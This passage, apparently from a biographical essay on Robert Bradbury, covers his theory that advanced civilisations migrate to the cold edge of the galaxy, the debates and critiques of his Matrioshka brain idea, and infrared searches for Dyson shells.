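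The next step is to look for cold places. An object drifting between the stars is heated mainly by starlight, which weakens away from the crowded centre of the galaxy. Far enough out, the object's temperature falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the distance, and the limit on computing rises at the same rate, until the temperature reaches that of the cosmic microwave background, 2.7 K. The outskirts are also safer, since supernovae and other violent events are rarer there. Ćirković and Bradbury thought the shortage of heavy elements there was another advantage. Stars make these elements by burning hydrogen and let most of the energy escape, whereas a civilisation could use unburnt hydrogen with less waste. Matter is scarcer farther out, which limits the migration, so they expected most of the advanced civilisations to be in a ring near the galaxy's edge.

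These civilisations would also be compact. A computer spread over great distances spends much of its time waiting for signals, so scattering its parts across the galaxy would gain little. Ćirković and Bradbury compared such a civilisation to a city-state, and remarked that human history has had countless city-states but no more than two dozen empires.

Radio searches would miss such a society for several reasons. They mostly examine stars near the Sun, and the society would be tens of thousands of light years away. It would see the solar system as it was before civilisation, so it would have no reason to send a message. It would also have little to discuss with minds trillions of times less capable. It might prefer to leave us undisturbed so that we could come up with a computer design it had overlooked. Bradbury nevertheless belonged to a group that had posted an invitation on the web to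 any alien probe that might be listening.

Ćirković and Bradbury therefore wanted astronomers to look for what a civilisation builds instead of waiting for its signals. They suggested searching for infrared waste heat, gamma rays from antimatter fuel, and artificial objects crossing in front of stars. The best test would be to look for engineering at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies. They also predicted that existing radio searches would find nothing, but this does little to support the theory, since anyone who thinks we are alone would predict the same.

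### Would they all stay at home?

The main difficulty is that the theory works only if nearly every civilisation behaves the same way. A single civilisation that preferred to spread could cross the galaxy in about ten million years at one per cent of the speed of light, a short time compared with a head start of 1.8 billion years. Ćirković and Bradbury themselves make the same objection to theories of self-destruction, which a single surviving civilisation would refute.

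Bradbury had faced this objection on the list in July 2001. He claimed that natural selection fails once a civilisation has arranged all its local matter as well as physics allows, because such a civilisation would hardly ever die and would from then on direct its own evolution. Hanson did not see how this followed. He wrote that humans have been conscious for a very long time and have kept evolving, and that some kinds of people, machines and future AIs will always copy themselves more than others. Some bacteria can also live indefinitely if nothing kills them, and selection still acts on them. When Bradbury suggested that all conscious beings might come to see expansion as pointless, Leitl joked that he would start to worry about suffocating, in case the air molecules in his room made a joint decision too.

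Hanson told Bradbury to write a paper on that point, and the one he wrote with Ćirković only partly does so. They list the pursuit of efficient computing as the last of their eight assumptions and admit that it is the most controversial. They defend it by arguing that a civilisation will want computing power whether it seeks pleasure or achievement. That may well be true, but a civilisation can get more computing either by using its energy better or by acquiring more energy, and the need for more energy is a reason to expand. Hanson's point about copying also still applies, since the few civilisations that did expand would soon outnumber the rest.

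They also answered the possible objection that the theory is too complicated. They argued that if a hundred civilisations had each destroyed themselves, we would need a hundred separate explanations, whereas migration follows from a few assumptions that apply to all. This is fair as far as the physics goes, because heat limits everyone's computers, but each civilisation would have to make the decision to migrate separately.

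The physics gives less reason to move outward than the paper implies. The paper gives the energy density near the Sun as 7 × 10⁻¹³ ergs per cubic centimetre for starlight and 4 × 10⁻¹³ for the background radiation. At those levels, a large black object with no power of its own would cool to about 3.5 K. Cooling from room temperature to 3.5 K, without leaving our part of the galaxy, would improve its computing by a factor of 86. Moving far enough out to reach 2.7 K would add only about 27 per cent. In the paper's own model of the galaxy, matter also becomes scarcer farther out, falling to about a tenth of its local density at 49,000 light years from the centre, less than twice the Sun's distance. Safety from supernovae looks like the better reason to go, though the paper also assumes that advanced civilisations could protect themselves from any single explosion.

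### *Year Million* and the reception of the Matrioshka brain

Bradbury reached a wider public in 2008 with "Under Construction", a chapter in *Year Million*, an anthology about the far future edited by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had also been a member of the Extropians list. By Bradbury's account, the chapter is fictional in form but describes in detail a plausible way to build a Matrioshka brain in our solar system, and several other contributors discuss the idea too. John Horgan reviewed the book in *The Wall Street Journal* on 13 June and mentioned Bradbury's term. Jon Turney reviewed it in *Nature* on 6 August and Brett Levy in the *Los Angeles Times* on 26 August.

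Scholars had started to cite the manuscript before that. The best-known case is Bostrom's paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate their ancestors in detail, almost none of the survivors choose to, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. To show that these simulations would be feasible, he took from Bradbury a rough figure of 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Bostrom thought that simulating the whole mental history of humanity might take up to 10³⁶ operations, so the machine could do it in about a millionth of a second. If Bradbury's figure were a million times too high, it would still take only about a second. Bostrom therefore needed only a rough estimate, and he used one for a planet-sized machine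 rather than the star-sized one Bradbury is known for.

Andreas Hein's *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) is about the kinds of AI that a probe to another star would need, and credits Bradbury with the Matrioshka brain. By then the term was an accepted label for a very large computer, and authors could use it without defending the design.

Specialists have been more critical of the design. Some time before the end of 2006, an editor signing as Chris objected on the Wikipedia discussion page that nesting was a poor use of material, because the outer shells would contain most of the mass but do little of the computing. Bradbury replied that he had allowed for this and now expected five to ten layers, with most of the computing near the star and most of the information storage farther out. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres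 as Work Extractors*, called Bradbury's discussion influential but supported Chris's objection, concluding that the best use of mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. Wright considered computing and other uses of energy but not storage, so this conclusion does not wholly refute Bradbury's reply. But the reply has the outer shells storing information, a more modest purpose than the one Bradbury gave them in 1999.

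Bradbury wrote in May 2009 that in about ten years of promoting the idea he had never heard anyone call it impossible. He said the worst criticism so far was that prominent microlensing astronomers refused to consider it. That August, someone proposed deleting the Wikipedia article on Matrioshka brains. The editors kept it and merged the article on Jupiter brains into it.

### Last years and the search for Dyson shells

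Bradbury kept the Aeiveos name after the partnership with Tako ended, and still listed the Seattle company as his affiliation on the paper with Ćirković. According to Dvorsky, he also attempted several technology ventures, often with poor results. Dvorsky does not name them, so it is unclear whether they were related to aging or computing.

Bradbury died suddenly of a stroke at the age of 54. Dvorsky's notice of 6 March 2011 places the death on the previous weekend.

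His last paper, with Ćirković and Dvorsky, came out later that year in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* as *Dysonian Approach to SETI: A Fruitful Middle Ground?* It gave the name "Dysonian SETI" to the search for what civilisations build, and Wright has since adopted the name as one of the terms for the field. As Centauri Dreams' *Eternal Monuments Among the Stars* (2012) explains, such a search does not require another civilisation to want to communicate. Nor do two civilisations have to be using radio at the same time, because a Dyson shell might outlast its builders. The three men also called for the study of how machine intelligence might evolve, as an earlier Centauri Dreams post (2012) noted. They recommended that radio searches continue alongside Dysonian ones, a milder position than that of the 2006 paper, which had called conventional SETI "fundamentally flawed".

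They also thought that astronomers were looking for shells at the wrong temperature. Dyson had imagined a habitat at about 300 K, but machines don't need that warmth, and the paper suggested a temperature nearer 50 K. A reader of Centauri Dreams raised the same problem with cold radiators that Bradbury had faced in 1999. A shell at 50 K would need about 1,300 times the surface area of one at 300 K and would do six times as much computing per joule. The colder shell makes sense only for builders who are short of energy and have material to spare.

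Infrared searches have not confirmed a Dyson shell of either kind. Wright's review describes a Japanese search of 384 nearby Sun-like stars that found no good candidates, and a 2009 study of data from the IRAS satellite whose four best candidates were probably distant red giants. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues picked out seven candidates, all small red dwarfs, from about five million stars. Tongtian Ren and colleagues soon found radio sources close to three of them, which suggested that dusty background galaxies were producing the extra infrared light. In 2025 sharper radio images showed that one source was very probably the active core of such a galaxy. Similar galaxies with weaker radio emission could also account for the other four candidates. The 2024 search was also poorly suited to detecting the cold shells that Bradbury expected, because it relied on the WISE space telescope,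 which observed at wavelengths up to 22 micrometres, while a shell at 50 K would be brightest near 58. IRAS observed at about that wavelength, but a cold shell is hard to tell there from an ordinary cloud of gas and dust.
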